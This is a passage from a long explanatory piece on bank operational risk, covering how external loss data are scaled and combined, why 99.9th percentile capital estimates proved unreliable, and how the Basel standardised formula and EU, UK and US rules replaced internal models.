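An event that cost one bank €100 million might have cost another much less, or might never have happened there, so a bank usually adjusts other banks' losses before using them. Adjusting for a bank's size is simple, but size explains little of why some losses are larger than others. Statisticians can also allow for losses missing from news databases, although the result depends heavily on their assumptions. Differences in banks' controls are the hardest to adjust for, because they are hard to measure.

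These problems correspond to three biases in external data. Reporting bias occurs when a source leaves out some losses or records them differently. For example, a news database contains many of the billion-euro losses but few of the €2 million ones. Control bias occurs because some banks prevent losses better than others, so the Barings loss is a poor guide for a bank whose traders cannot process their own deals. Scale bias comes from differences in bank size. A bank with €20 billion in revenue makes more payments than one with €2 billion, and its largest payments are probably larger too.

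### Adjusting a loss for size

The usual adjustment assumes that losses grow with a power of the bank's size:

L = R^a × F.

L is the loss, R is the bank's revenue, and F covers everything else that affects the loss. If the exponent a is 1, losses are proportional to revenue. If a is 0, size makes no difference. To convert another bank's loss, a bank assumes that F would have been the same and multiplies the loss by

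(own revenue / other bank's revenue)^a.

Shih, Samad-Khan and Medapa, then consultants at PricewaterhouseCoopers, estimated the exponent a in *Is The Size Of An Operational Loss Related To Firm Size?* (2000). They compared losses with firms' revenue, assets and number of employees, and found the strongest relationship with revenue. An ordinary regression on the logarithms gave a = 0.15. Larger firms' losses varied more, so they ran a second regression that gave those firms less weight, which raised a to 0.23.

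Suppose a bank with €20 billion in revenue loses €100 million, and a bank with €2 billion in revenue wants to know its equivalent loss. With a = 0.23, the equivalent is 100 × 0.1^0.23, or about €59 million. With a = 0.15, it is about €71 million. Scaling the loss in proportion to revenue (a = 1) would give only €10 million and make the smaller bank look much safer than it is.

The relationship between size and loss was statistically clear, but revenue explained only about 5% of the variation in the ordinary regression, whose statistics imply a sample of about 1,860 losses. With a = 0.23, a bank with ten times the revenue has losses only 1.7 times as large, whereas two losses at the same bank can differ a thousandfold. Shih and colleagues suspected that most of the remaining variation came from the type of business, the competence of managers and the quality of controls. Some of it must be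 luck, since the same weak control can let through a €50,000 fraud one year and a €50 million fraud the next.

A reporting threshold can make a bank's size seem to affect its losses less than it does. Suppose a small bank's losses follow the lognormal curve from the previous section, with a median of €20,000, and a larger bank's losses are all twice as large. If both banks report only losses above €20,000, the median reported loss is about €77,000 at the small bank and €103,000 at the large one. An analyst comparing these medians would conclude that the large bank's losses are only a third larger. The gap shrinks because the threshold excludes a larger share of the small bank's losses, leaving only those that are unusually large for that bank.

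### More losses, or larger ones?

A large bank could lose more each year because its losses are more frequent, larger or both. Na, Couto Miranda and colleagues (2005) separated these effects in *Data Scaling for Operational Risk Modelling*, using data from the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. They compared average weekly losses with gross income for six parts of the bank and eight business lines in external data. The table gives the exponent for each quantity.

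| Quantity | Exponent | Effect of ten times the income | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss per week | 1.06 | 11.5 times | 81% |
| Number of losses per week | 0.77 | 5.9 times | 69% |
| Average size of a loss | 0.29 | 1.9 times | 18% |

The exponent for the average size was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so larger units lost more mainly because they had more losses. The 81% is compatible with the 5% that Shih and colleagues found, because averaging over many weeks removes most of the random variation in individual losses. The 81% is also based on only 14 data points.

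Na and colleagues trusted the totals more than the other two results. They report that staff can argue fiercely over whether to record a loss as one event of 10 million or ten events of 1 million, but the total is the same either way.

If a bank's size mainly affects how often it has losses, a bank should adjust the number of losses even if it leaves their amounts alone. The example bank from the previous section has ten losses a year above €1 million and a 99.9th percentile annual loss of €1.6 billion. A bank with ten times its income would have about 59 such losses a year. With the same severity curve, its 99.9th percentile annual loss would be about €6.6 billion, roughly four times as high.

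Dahen and Dionne (2007), in *Scaling Models for the Severity and Frequency of External Operational Loss Data*, added more characteristics to the formula. They explained the size of losses above $1 million by the firm's size and location, the business line and the type of risk. For example, a small Canadian lender can use their formula to convert a large American broker's loss, in several steps, into an equivalent loss of its own. Dahen and Dionne also modelled the number of losses and found that a negative binomial distribution fitted better than a Poisson. The negative binomial allows the number to vary more than it would if losses occurred at random at a steady rate, as one would expect when some banks are riskier than others of the same size. In the published version, Dahen and Dionne (2010) corrected for selection bias in the external data and used a model that allows for more banks with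 no losses than a standard count distribution would predict. They tested the resulting risk estimates on data not used to fit the model.

If these severity formulas multiply every loss at a bank by the same number, they change the scale of the severity curve but not its shape, ξ. If large banks have a heavier tail, and not just larger losses throughout, no single multiplier can convert their losses to fit a small bank.

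Cope and Labbi (2008), in *Operational loss scaling by exposure indicators*, applied quantile regression to ORX data to examine how losses vary with firm size and geographical region. This method estimates separately how a characteristic affects small, typical and large losses. If moving from a small bank to a large one doubled the median loss but multiplied the 99th percentile by eight, quantile regression would estimate both effects, while an ordinary regression would give a single figure. Cope and Labbi also tested whether a simple shift of the loss distribution could describe the differences, and developed a procedure to deal with the distortion that reporting thresholds cause.

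In *A scaling model for severity of operational losses using generalized additive models*, Ganegoda and Evans (2012) conclude that bank size does change the shape of the tail. They combined losses from banks with different sizes and reporting thresholds, let the parameters of the severity curve vary with size, and found a heavier tail at larger banks. For very large banks, the tail index (1/ξ) could fall below 1, which would make the average loss infinite. If they are right, a small bank that uses a power law to scale down a very large bank's losses will still overestimate its own extreme risks.

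Using real losses, Torresetti and Le Pera concluded in *A comparison of alternative mixing models for external data in operational risk* that scaling by size was not a sensible way to add external data to a bank's loss curve for a given type of risk. They had better results with methods that control how much influence the external data have, including Bayesian ones.

### Choosing which losses to pool

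Banks can avoid some scaling by combining only losses that already look alike, as Cope did with the types of loss in the ORX database.

Suppose retail fraud losses have a median of €40,000 and a 99th percentile of €400,000 in Western Europe, and €80,000 and €800,000 in North America. Doubling the European losses would align both figures, so one curve might fit both groups. If the North American 99th percentile were €4 million, doubling would align the medians but not the tails, and the groups should stay separate. Doubling also raises the threshold of the European data from €20,000 to €40,000, so the analyst has to allow for the two sets of data starting at different amounts.

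Groups that look alike may still have different tails. The two kinds of bank at the end of the previous section, with ξ = 0.6 and ξ = 1, had 99.9th percentile annual losses of €0.33 billion and €8 billion. With 100 large losses from each kind, a standard test would miss the difference in their tails about two-thirds of the time. With 1,000 from each, it would almost always detect it. Grouping losses this way is therefore least reliable for rare types of loss, which banks most need to pool.

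A bank can also remove losses that could not happen to it. If it has no staff in Brazil, it can safely ignore claims by Brazilian employees. The bank takes a greater risk if it removes a rogue-trading loss because it believes its own controls would have stopped it, since managers at Barings also believed their trader was making safe profits. ORX's records make this harder to judge because they do not show which control failed.

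### Losses that never reach the news

Databases of public losses need a further correction for their bias towards large losses. Suppose 5% of €5 million losses and 90% of €500 million losses become public. In a database with 50 of the smaller losses and nine of the larger ones, the smaller ones appear about six times as common. Dividing each count by the share that becomes public gives 1,000 smaller losses and ten larger ones, so the smaller ones are actually 100 times as common.

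Nobody knows the true percentages, so they have to come from a model. At the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, de Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues (2003), in *Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk*, built one for two commercial databases of losses above $1 million. They limited it to losses in the United States and assumed that

density of recorded losses ∝ f(x) × G(x).

Here x is the logarithm of the loss in millions of dollars, f(x) shows how common losses of that size really are, and G(x) is the chance that such a loss becomes public. For f, they chose a curve under which the chance that a loss exceeds y million dollars is y^(−1/b). A higher b means a heavier tail, as with ξ. For G, they chose an S-shaped curve that rises from near zero for small losses to near one for very large losses. They then looked for the parameter values that made the recorded losses most probable.

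The estimates of b were similar in the two databases, at 0.64 and 0.66. A loss of $86 million had an even chance of appearing in the data. One loss in a hundred exceeded $300 million in the raw data, but the corrected curve put that level at about $20 million, so a bank that used the raw data would greatly overestimate its risk.

Small errors in b still have a large effect on the estimated loss. For a bank with 60 losses a year above $1 million, de Fontnouvelle and colleagues calculated a 99.9th percentile annual loss of $600 million with b = 0.55 and $4 billion with b = 0.75.

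The correction also rests on assumptions that the news data cannot confirm. Small losses might be scarce in a database because they are rare or because they stay secret, and the records show only the combined effect. The model separates the two by assuming particular shapes for f and G. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues found that recorded losses clearly differed between business lines, but could not tell whether the losses themselves differed or only the chance of publicity. The model also fitted the extreme tail less well, predicting a maximum loss of $1.8 billion for one database whose largest loss was about $3 billion.

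They found no significant difference in b between banks above and below the median size, which seems to contradict Ganegoda and Evans. But splitting banks into halves is a crude test that could miss a difference affecting only the very largest banks.

Experts can provide an independent estimate of G. In *Using External Data in Operational Risk*, Guillen and colleagues asked specialists at an international insurer how likely losses of different types and sizes were to be reported, then used the answers to adjust the public data. A consortium could go further and count how many of its members' losses of each size had appeared in the news, since its records include losses that stayed private.

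### Combining other banks' losses with a bank's own

Once a bank has adjusted the external losses, it must decide how much weight to give them. Simply adding them to its own records can badly distort the result. In *How to avoid overestimating capital charges for op risk*, Baud, Frachot and Roncalli warned that careless pooling can make a bank's capital figure too high. They developed a method at Crédit Lyonnais to prevent this.

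Different reporting thresholds can cause this. Suppose the example bank has 400 losses a year above €20,000, of which ten exceed €1 million. Over ten years, it records 4,000 losses, 100 of them above €1 million. It then adds 400 losses from a commercial database that starts at €1 million. Losses above €1 million now make up 500 of the 4,400 records, or 11.4% instead of 2.5%. If the bank applies that share to its own 400 losses a year, it will expect 45 losses of that size a year instead of ten. Its estimate of the 99.9th percentile annual loss will rise from €1.6 billion to about €5.3 billion, even if the external losses came from banks exactly like it.

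This error makes the estimate too high, whereas ignoring a single threshold in the previous section made it too low. It arises because the bank has added other banks' large losses without their small ones. The bank can avoid it by correcting each record for its own threshold, or by using the external losses only to fit the curve above €1 million.

Another approach is to fit separate curves to each source and average them. Shevchenko and Peters give the general form:

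F(x) = w₁ × F_scenario(x) + w₂ × F_own(x) + (1 − w₁ − w₂) × F_external(x).

Each F is the distribution function from one source, and experts choose the weights. The weights greatly affect estimates of extreme losses because, for large enough losses, nearly all the risk comes from the curve with the heavier tail. Suppose a bank's own curve has ξ = 0.6, the external curve has ξ = 1, and the bank gives scenarios no weight. The bank's 99.9th percentile annual loss is €0.33 billion with no weight on the external curve, about €0.95 billion with a weight of 10%, and €4 billion with equal weights.

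Shevchenko and Peters describe a rule that saves a bank from choosing the weights by hand. It weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its variance, the square of its standard error, so the more precise estimate gets more weight. In the previous section, the bank's own estimate of ξ had a standard error of 0.18 and the pool's had 0.02, so the rule would give the bank's own losses a weight of only about 1%. But the rule assumes that both estimates are unbiased, and Shevchenko and Peters question that assumption when one estimate comes from other banks.

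### Credibility

Insurers have a method that takes differences between firms into account. Credibility theory averages a firm's own experience with the group's, and gives the firm's own more weight as its records grow longer or as firms in the group differ more. For the number of losses, a bank's estimated yearly rate is

w × (its own average) + (1 − w) × (the pool's average),

with

w = T / (T + m/v).

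T is the number of years of data the bank has, m is the average yearly rate across banks, and v is the variance of the true rates between banks. The formula is rewritten from one that Shevchenko and Peters derive by treating each bank's unknown rate as a draw from a common distribution.

Suppose banks in a pool average ten large losses a year, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 2, so v = 4 and m/v = 2.5. One bank averages six large losses a year. Its estimate changes as follows if that average stays the same:

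| Years of own data | Weight on own average | Estimated losses a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 |
| 1 | 29% | 8.9 |
| 5 | 67% | 7.3 |
| 10 | 80% | 6.8 |
| 20 | 89% | 6.4 |

Six losses instead of ten in one year could easily be luck, so the estimate stays close to the pool's average. Luck becomes an unlikely explanation if the bank still averages six after 20 years. If the banks' true rates had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 2, the pool would be a poorer guide to any one bank, and the bank's own average would already get 93% of the weight after five years.

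*A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory* (Bühlmann, Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2007) applies the same idea to the size of large losses. In the model, the chance that a loss above $1 million exceeds x million dollars is x^(−θ), so a lower θ means a heavier tail. The paper's example is a bank with ten risk categories and ten losses in each. Estimates of θ from each category alone ranged from 1.28 to 6.96, mostly because ten losses are too few to estimate θ reliably.

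The model corrects these estimates in two stages. One stage combines each category's own estimate, weighted 0.45, with the average for the whole bank, 3.16, weighted 0.55. The other adjusts the bank's average towards the industry's. With an assumed industry value of 5.0 and a weight of 0.78 on the bank's own data, the bank's average rises to 3.56, which means a lighter tail and less capital.

For the riskiest category, θ estimated from its own data is 1.28, which means about one in 19 of its losses above $1 million should exceed $10 million. After both corrections, θ is 2.54 and the figure is about one in 350. The corrections are sensible if the category was merely unlucky, but if it really is more dangerous than the others, the model greatly understates its risk until more losses occur.

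The original model can also use experts' opinions about how the categories differ. Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2007) thought the model could be too sensitive to those opinions, and proposed a Bayesian alternative in *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data*. Their method starts with a distribution of possible values for the bank, based on industry data, then updates it using the bank's own losses and its experts' estimates. If the experts disagree widely, their estimates have less influence. The method assumes that experts form their opinions without regard to the bank's recorded losses, which is hard to ensure when they work there.

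Credibility methods could also let banks reveal less. To calculate the industry values, a pool needs each bank's estimated parameters and some measure of their precision, but not the individual losses. Bühlmann and colleagues suggested that regulators would ideally calculate these values and give every bank the same ones. They thought it might be unrealistic at the time to expect banks to disclose their parameters. If banks didn't disclose them, a bank would have to estimate the industry values from other banks' large losses.

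## How reliable are the estimates, and why did regulators stop relying on them?

Estimates of the 99.9th percentile annual loss are too uncertain to set a bank's capital, even when they draw on hundreds of thousands of pooled losses. Researchers applied two accepted methods to the same ORX data and got estimates of €57 billion and €117 billion. In 2017 the Basel Committee replaced banks' own models with a single formula based on a bank's income and its average past losses, but let national regulators leave past losses out of the formula. The EU and the UK do so, and US regulators proposed in March 2026 to do the same.

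### Why a bank can hardly test its estimate

The example bank from the earlier sections has a true 99.9th percentile annual loss of €1.6 billion. Even with ten years of records from 80 identical banks, the 95% range for its estimate would run from about €1.15 billion to €2.2 billion. The bank would need records of about 80,000 large losses to narrow that range to 10% either way. The 80 banks would take a century to record that many, and their products, controls and laws would have to stay the same throughout.

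Cope and colleagues, who judged many of these problems insurmountable in 2009, also examined how to validate a bank's model. The Risk Accounting Standards Board points out in its *Comment on Operational Risk Measurement, Supervisory Evidence, and Forward-Looking Risk Sensitivity* (2026) that validation is easier for market risk, because a bank can compare its model with price movements every day. If the model predicts that losses will exceed a certain amount on 1% of trading days, the bank should see two or three such days a year, and ten would be a clear warning. An operational risk model makes one prediction a year, about a total loss that the bank should almost never reach.

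Suppose that, under a bank's model, yearly losses should exceed a certain total once in a thousand years, but they actually exceed it once in a hundred. The bank still has a 90% chance of going ten years without exceeding that total, compared with 99% if the model were correct. Ten years without such losses are therefore very weak evidence that the model is right.

A pool allows a better test because eighty banks produce 800 yearly totals in ten years. If all their models are right, about one of those totals should exceed the bank's estimate, compared with about eight if all the models are wrong by as much as in the example. But this works only if banks have bad years independently of one another. If one scandal pushes eight banks over their estimates in the same year, those eight results are closer to one piece of evidence than to eight. The test also evaluates the models as a group, so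 a supervisor could not use it to identify which bank had a bad one.

Cope and colleagues concluded that regulators should change the rules to avoid these difficulties. But a year later one of those colleagues, Mignola (2010), suggested in *Challenges in measuring operational risks from loss data* that this might only partly solve the problems.

Regulators could make the estimates less sensitive to error by asking instead for the 99th percentile, the yearly total that a bank exceeds once in a century. For the example bank, this is about €250 million. If the bank used only its own ten years of records, an error of one standard error in ξ, the shape of the tail, would change the estimate to €93 million or €710 million, depending on the direction of the error. The higher figure is about eight times the lower one, compared with 17 times at the 99.9th percentile. A regulator could then add a margin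 of safety by multiplying every bank's figure by the same factor. Choosing that factor would still require a guess about the extreme tail, but the guess would be the same for every bank.

### Two answers from the same records

*Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* compares two methods that were acceptable under the advanced measurement approach, using the losses of 74 ORX banks. The first is the analytical method. It calculates the unexpected loss, which is the gap between an average year and the 99.9th percentile, as

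unexpected loss = φ × √(λ(μ² + σ²)).

Here λ is the average number of losses a year, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of their sizes. The square root is the standard deviation of the yearly total, and φ is the number of standard deviations between an average year and the 99.9th percentile. The second method is the loss distribution approach, which uses a Poisson distribution for the number of losses and a generalised Pareto distribution for their sizes. The table gives the results for all the banks combined.

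| | Analytical method | Loss distribution approach |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | €23.8 billion | €44.8 billion |
| Unexpected loss | €32.9 billion | €72.6 billion |
| 99.9th percentile annual loss | €56.7 billion | €117.5 billion |
| 99.9th percentile as a share of 2017 gross income | 5.7% | 11.8% |

The methods disagree even about the average annual loss. The analytical method calculates it directly from the recorded losses. A fitted heavy-tailed curve also allows for losses larger than any recorded, which may explain why its average is almost twice as high. But the analytical method has its own weakness when losses follow a generalised Pareto curve with ξ of 0.5 or more. The true standard deviation is then infinite, so the standard deviation of the recorded losses depends mainly on the few largest and tends to grow as more losses are recorded.

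Supervisors could widen the gap further, because Basel II let a bank hold capital for unexpected losses alone if it could show that it already covered expected losses in its ordinary business. By these estimates, a bank with €10 billion of gross income might have had to hold anywhere from €330 million to €1.18 billion. The simplest Basel II method, a flat 15% of gross income, would have required €1.5 billion.

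The paper treats this spread as some support for replacing banks' models with a standard formula. Its estimates use the records of all 74 banks. A single bank has far fewer records, so the spread in its estimates could well be greater.

Two analysts who both use the loss distribution approach can also reach different estimates, because each has to choose a severity curve. In the study by Chernobai and colleagues, switching from a lognormal curve to a generalised Pareto curve raised the corrected result about sixfold.

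A bank's own records may not help much in choosing between the two. Suppose an analyst fits a lognormal curve to the amounts by which the example bank's losses exceed €1 million, with the same median and 99th percentile as the true generalised Pareto curve. For any size of loss, the share of losses that are smaller differs by at most three percentage points between the two curves. A standard test on the bank's 100 losses would rarely distinguish them. But the loss that the bank should expect to exceed once in 1,000 years is €0.42 billion on the lognormal curve and €1.6 billion on the true one.

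The pool's 8,000 losses would usually be enough to reject the lognormal curve. They would help much less in choosing between two curves that differ only for losses above €500 million, because the pool would probably contain just three or four losses that large.

### Problems that more records do not solve

In the years before the 2008 crisis, banks sold mortgage-backed securities to customers under misleading terms, among other improper practices. Relative to the ORX banks' income, losses peaked in 2009 by date of discovery and in 2011 by date of recognition. Most of the rise came from improper business practices at large banks, where the amounts lost rose sharply without a similar rise in the number of losses. A bank that had estimated its number of losses perfectly in 2007 would therefore still have underestimated its risk.

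Adding more banks to the pool would not have helped much, because they were all operating in the same boom. Suppose a wave of mis-selling hits most large banks once every 30 years on average. A pool with 16 years of data then has a 58% chance of containing no such wave, whether it has eight members or 80. If it does contain one, it will have dozens of huge losses, all from that single wave.

Shared losses also matter to supervisors because they can hit many banks at once, a risk that no single bank's estimate captures. If 80 banks exceed their 99.9th percentile annual losses independently, one of them will do so about every 13 years, usually while the others are healthy. If a single cause is always behind these losses and affects every bank, all 80 will exceed that level in the same year, about once every thousand years on average, which could destroy a banking system. Each bank's 99.9th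 percentile is the same in both cases.

Old records also reflect the technology and law of their time. A bank that moves its payments to a cloud supplier might replace thousands of clerical errors with one long outage every few decades, but its past records would contain only the clerical errors. A court ruling can turn years of past sales into potential claims, even though the bank's staff and controls haven't changed.

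A modeller can adjust for a change like this by using scenarios, but the estimate then depends on the judgement of the people who wrote them. Although their judgement may be the best information available, it is a poor basis for comparing the capital of two banks whose managers chose different scenarios.

### What the models were good for

A defender of the models could accept all of these criticisms and still argue that the work required by the advanced measurement approach could improve a bank's understanding of its risks, even if the final capital figure was unreliable.

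Some evidence supports this view. Few banks in the Basel Committee's first data exercise considered their records complete. Under the current rules, banks need ten years of good loss data but can start with five if they have no more. The Basel Committee does not expect banks that used the advanced approach to need this concession, presumably because they have kept proper records for long enough.

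The Risk Accounting Standards Board, which develops methods for measuring operational risk, supports removing the models from capital rules but thinks they can still help a bank manage its risks and plan its capital.

The models were probably not the only reason that records improved. The financial crisis and the fines that followed would have drawn banks' attention to operational losses anyway, and pools such as ORX had their own data standards. The argument is a good reason for Basel II to have made banks record their losses and think about severe ones, but not for it to have let them set their own capital requirements, which rewards a bank for preferring whichever acceptable method gives the lower figure.

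### One formula for every bank

In March 2016, the Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* proposed replacing banks' models with a standard formula. The Committee had reviewed the models and found them complex and too varied to compare. Two banks with similar risks could report different capital ratios because they had modelled those risks differently, and this had eroded confidence in the ratios.

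Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope, who had all worked on the 2009 paper that called the problems with the models insurmountable, also criticized the new approach. In *Comments on the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision proposal*, they tested the formula under hypothetical and realistic conditions and found that it did not respond properly to changes in a bank's risks.

Banks also worried about the cost. According to *Revised SMA could allow banks to ignore past op risk losses*, an industry survey found that the 2016 version could raise operational risk capital by 75%. The Committee then revised its proposal so that national regulators could leave past losses out of the calculation. One European bank expected the revised version to require about as much capital as its own model, and one American bank thought it might need much less.

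The Committee published the final standard in December 2017. Under this standard,

operational risk capital = BIC × ILM.

BIC, the business indicator component, depends on the size of the bank's business. ILM, the internal loss multiplier, raises or lowers the result according to the bank's own losses.

To find the BIC, a bank first calculates its business indicator, a three-year average of income and expenses from interest, leases and dividends, from fee-based and other services, and from trading and other financial activity. It then adds 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. A bank with a business indicator of about €6.9 billion therefore has a BIC of about €1 billion. The percentages rise on the assumption that operational risk grows faster than the business.

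The multiplier is

ILM = ln(e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8).

Here ln is the natural logarithm and LC is the loss component, which equals 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the previous ten years. The bank subtracts insurance payments and other recoveries it has received, then counts events that still cost it at least €20,000. National supervisors can raise this threshold to €100,000 for banks with a business indicator above €1 billion.

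Suppose a bank has a BIC of €1 billion and average losses of €100 million a year. Its loss component is €1.5 billion, so LC/BIC is 1.5 and

ILM = ln(1.718 + 1.5^0.8) = ln(3.10) = 1.13.

The bank needs €1.13 billion of capital for operational risk. If its average losses were €50 million instead, its multiplier would be 0.92 and it would need €0.92 billion. The next table gives the results for other levels of loss.

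| Average annual losses | Loss component | Multiplier | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 0.54 | €0.54 billion |
| €50 million | €0.75 billion | 0.92 | €0.92 billion |
| €67 million | €1 billion | 1.00 | €1.00 billion |
| €100 million | €1.5 billion | 1.13 | €1.13 billion |
| €200 million | €3 billion | 1.42 | €1.42 billion |
| €1 billion | €15 billion | 2.35 | €2.35 billion |

The logarithm makes capital rise much more slowly than losses. When average losses rise from €100 million to €1 billion, the requirement only about doubles. This keeps one disastrous loss from producing an absurd requirement, but it also means the formula does not estimate how bad the next disaster could be.

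Suppose a bank with average annual losses of €50 million suffers a single loss of €5 billion. Its ten-year average rises to about €550 million, and its required capital rises from €0.92 billion to about €1.96 billion. The increase comes after the loss, when the bank has the least money to meet it. Ten years later, the loss drops out of the average and the requirement falls again, whether or not the bank has fixed what caused the loss.

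The formula also uses less of the loss record than a model would. A bank that loses €50 million every year gets the same multiplier as one that loses €500 million once in ten years, although the second is more likely to have a heavy tail. Other banks' losses don't enter the calculation, so pooled data no longer directly affect a bank's minimum requirement.

### Does the formula reward under-recording?

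A multiplier that depends on recorded losses gives a bank a reason not to record them. For the bank with a BIC of €1 billion and a multiplier of 1, every extra €1 million of recorded losses raises its capital requirement by about €440,000 for ten years. If capital costs five percentage points a year more than borrowing, recording the €1 million costs the bank about €220,000 over those ten years, on top of the loss itself.

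Hiding a large loss completely would be difficult, since the money has to leave the bank's accounts. Reclassifying it might be easier. A bank could record a loan obtained by fraud as an ordinary lending loss, or count 100 thefts of €15,000 as separate events instead of one event of €1.5 million. Counted separately, each theft would fall below the threshold and be left out of the calculation.

The Basel rules are meant to prevent this. A bank must have processes for independently reviewing its loss data, and national supervisors should check the data periodically. If the data are not good enough, the bank must publicly disclose that it has excluded them and hold capital of at least 100% of its BIC.

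This minimum penalizes a bank whose multiplier would have been 0.92, whereas poor records could reduce the requirement by 12% for a bank that should have had 1.13. The supervisor can prevent this reduction by imposing a higher multiplier, but only if it suspects that the bank's true losses are high.

The capital rules are also stricter than a voluntary pool's rules on provisions. A bank could withhold a lawsuit provision from ORX, but the Basel Committee requires the bank to count it immediately. If the bank sets aside €1 million in 2018 and settles for €1.2 million in 2019, it records €1 million for 2018 and the remaining €200,000 for 2019.

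Setting the multiplier to 1 removes a bank's capital incentive both to hide losses and to prevent them. A bank that spends €10 million on better fraud controls still saves the money that criminals would have stolen, but it no longer gets a lower capital requirement. Which effect matters more depends mainly on how well supervisors can check the bank's loss records, and a fixed multiplier is safer if they cannot check them.

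### Do past losses predict future ones?

Research by Curti and Migueis at the Federal Reserve suggests that a bank's past losses help to predict its future losses. According to the Risk Accounting Standards Board's summary of their 2023 paper, this holds even after allowing for a wide range of the bank's financial characteristics. Past losses probably reflect things that accounts do not measure, such as the quality of a bank's controls and its appetite for risk. This supports including them in a capital formula, which there would be little reason to do if they were only bad luck.

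They also found that the frequency of past losses is generally a better predictor than their severity, probably because frequency is more stable. Over ten years, the example bank should have about 100 losses above €1 million, and the actual count will usually be within 10 or so of that. But a single event could double the total cost of those losses.

This is awkward for the Basel formula, which uses the average amount lost and ignores the number of events. A multiplier based on the number of events might predict better, but it would be easier to manipulate, because a bank could lower it by combining many losses into one event. Deciding what counts as one event is already among the most subjective judgments in loss reporting.

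Leaving out past losses puts more weight on the business indicator, which has its own critics. An article in the ABA Banking Journal (2024) called the US regulators' proposed version a crude proxy and said the resulting charge grossly overestimated severe losses. The journal's publisher, the American Bankers Association, had an interest in the outcome because it represents banks that would have had to hold the extra capital. Still, income is an incomplete measure of operational risk. The business indicator could give the same risk estimate for two payment businesses with similar income, even if, in an example from the Risk Accounting Standards Board, one has modern, well-tested systems and the other has old systems and unresolved audit findings.

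Past losses may not distinguish those two businesses either, if the old systems have not yet failed. The Board therefore suggests that regulators collect standard information on the state of banks' controls, such as test results, overdue repairs and near misses, and study whether it predicts losses. It does not want this information to affect minimum capital, at least until someone has tested it. This information resembles the control factors Basel II required in banks' models, except that every bank would report it in the same way.

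### The rules in the EU, the UK and the US

The Basel standard sets the multiplier to 1 for banks with a business indicator of €1 billion or less, and lets national regulators do the same for larger banks. Regulators who use this option must still make banks publish the loss information the standard requires. Banks must therefore keep recording their losses even when those losses don't affect the capital calculation.

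The European Union has in effect set the multiplier to 1. Under capital rules that have applied since January 2025, a bank's requirement equals its business indicator component. Banks with a business indicator of €750 million or more must still keep loss records. On 3 September 2026, the EU's Official Journal published detailed rules on which losses count and how banks must classify them, according to MLex's *EU banks face detailed new rules for measuring operational risk* (2026).

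The United Kingdom's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, also chose a multiplier of 1 in its near-final rules of December 2023. In January 2025 it moved the rules' start date to 1 January 2027.

American regulators at first took the opposite approach. In 2023 they proposed a multiplier with a floor of 1, so a bad loss record could have raised a bank's capital requirement but a good one could not have lowered it. The proposal failed after opposition from Congress, the banking industry and some Federal Reserve governors (Mayer Brown, *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements*, 2026).

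The regulators formally withdrew the 2023 proposal and issued a new one on 19 March 2026. Billingsley's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), a memorandum to the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of the three agencies responsible, explains the new calculation. Risk-weighted assets for operational risk would equal 12.5 times the business indicator component, with no adjustment for a bank's own losses. The factor is 12.5 because a bank must hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets. Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies' Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026) confirms that the agencies removed the loss multiplier in response to comments, and adds that they would ask for less loss data than in the 2023 proposal.

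Past losses do affect the proposal in one way. Income and expenses from investment management, investment services and some treasury services would count for 70% less than under the Basel standard, because loss data show that these activities have historically carried less operational risk. For this, regulators need to know only that some activities lose less than others, and records from many banks can establish that more reliably than they can a 99.9th percentile loss for each bank.

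Whether the proposal would reduce operational risk capital depends on what it is compared with. The agencies estimate that the largest bank holding companies would have $927 billion in operational risk-weighted assets under the proposal, compared with $1,745 billion under the current models. But these companies must also meet a second set of requirements, which is stricter for some of them. Compared with whichever set is now stricter for each company, and including related proposals on stress tests and surcharges, the agencies expect the capital required for operational risk to rise from $113 billion to $130 billion.

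Better Markets (2026), a non-profit group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, opposes the reductions relative to the Basel standard. It argues that operational risk is growing because of cyber attacks and banks' dependence on a few technology suppliers, and that the agencies have not shown the Basel requirements to be excessive. Loss data are only a partial test of these arguments, because records from the past decade may contain few of the failures that concern the group most.

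The agencies accepted comments until 18 June 2026 and proposed no effective date. In March, Mayer Brown thought the agencies would probably finish the rule later that year, while Better Markets expected it to take effect in 2028 or later. The advanced measurement approach, which the Basel Committee abandoned years ago, remains part of American capital rules until a final rule replaces the current one.

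Even without a multiplier, past losses would still affect American banks' capital through stress tests. The Federal Reserve's *Operational Risk Model* describes how the Fed adjusts historical losses for banks' assets and uses them to project losses in a severe recession. Until the 2026 test, its projections were mainly an average of two results, one from a loss distribution and one from a regression linking losses to the state of the economy. The Fed proposed to drop the regression and rely mainly on the distribution.

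## What else have pooled loss records shown?

Pooled loss records show that banks take more than a year, on average, to discover a loss and enter it in their accounts, so the most recent figures tend to understate losses. Losses rise after periods of unusually low interest rates and are lower where supervision is stronger. In American supervisory records, banks that invested more in AI had higher losses, although it is less certain that AI caused them. Banks use pooled data to compare themselves with their peers and to check their scenarios. Total losses have fallen in recent years, but this does not show that pooling prevents them.

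### How long losses stay hidden

*Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* measured these delays in the ORX data. On average, 251 days passed between an event and its discovery, and another 184 before the bank recognised the loss in its accounts. The table gives the average number of days for each event type. Some totals differ by a day because of rounding.

| Event type | Occurrence to discovery | Discovery to recognition | Total |
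|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and infrastructure failures | 77 | 63 | 139 |
| Disasters | 60 | 132 | 192 |
| External fraud | 117 | 81 | 199 |
| Transactions and process management | 254 | 143 | 397 |
| Internal fraud | 299 | 149 | 448 |
| Employee-related | 165 | 448 | 613 |
| Improper business practices | 566 | 261 | 827 |

Banks notice system failures quickly but take longer to discover fraud by employees, who try to hide it. Improper business practices take the longest to discover, and the lawsuits that follow can further delay recognition of the losses. The recorded average delays are probably too low, because they leave out losses that banks have yet to discover.

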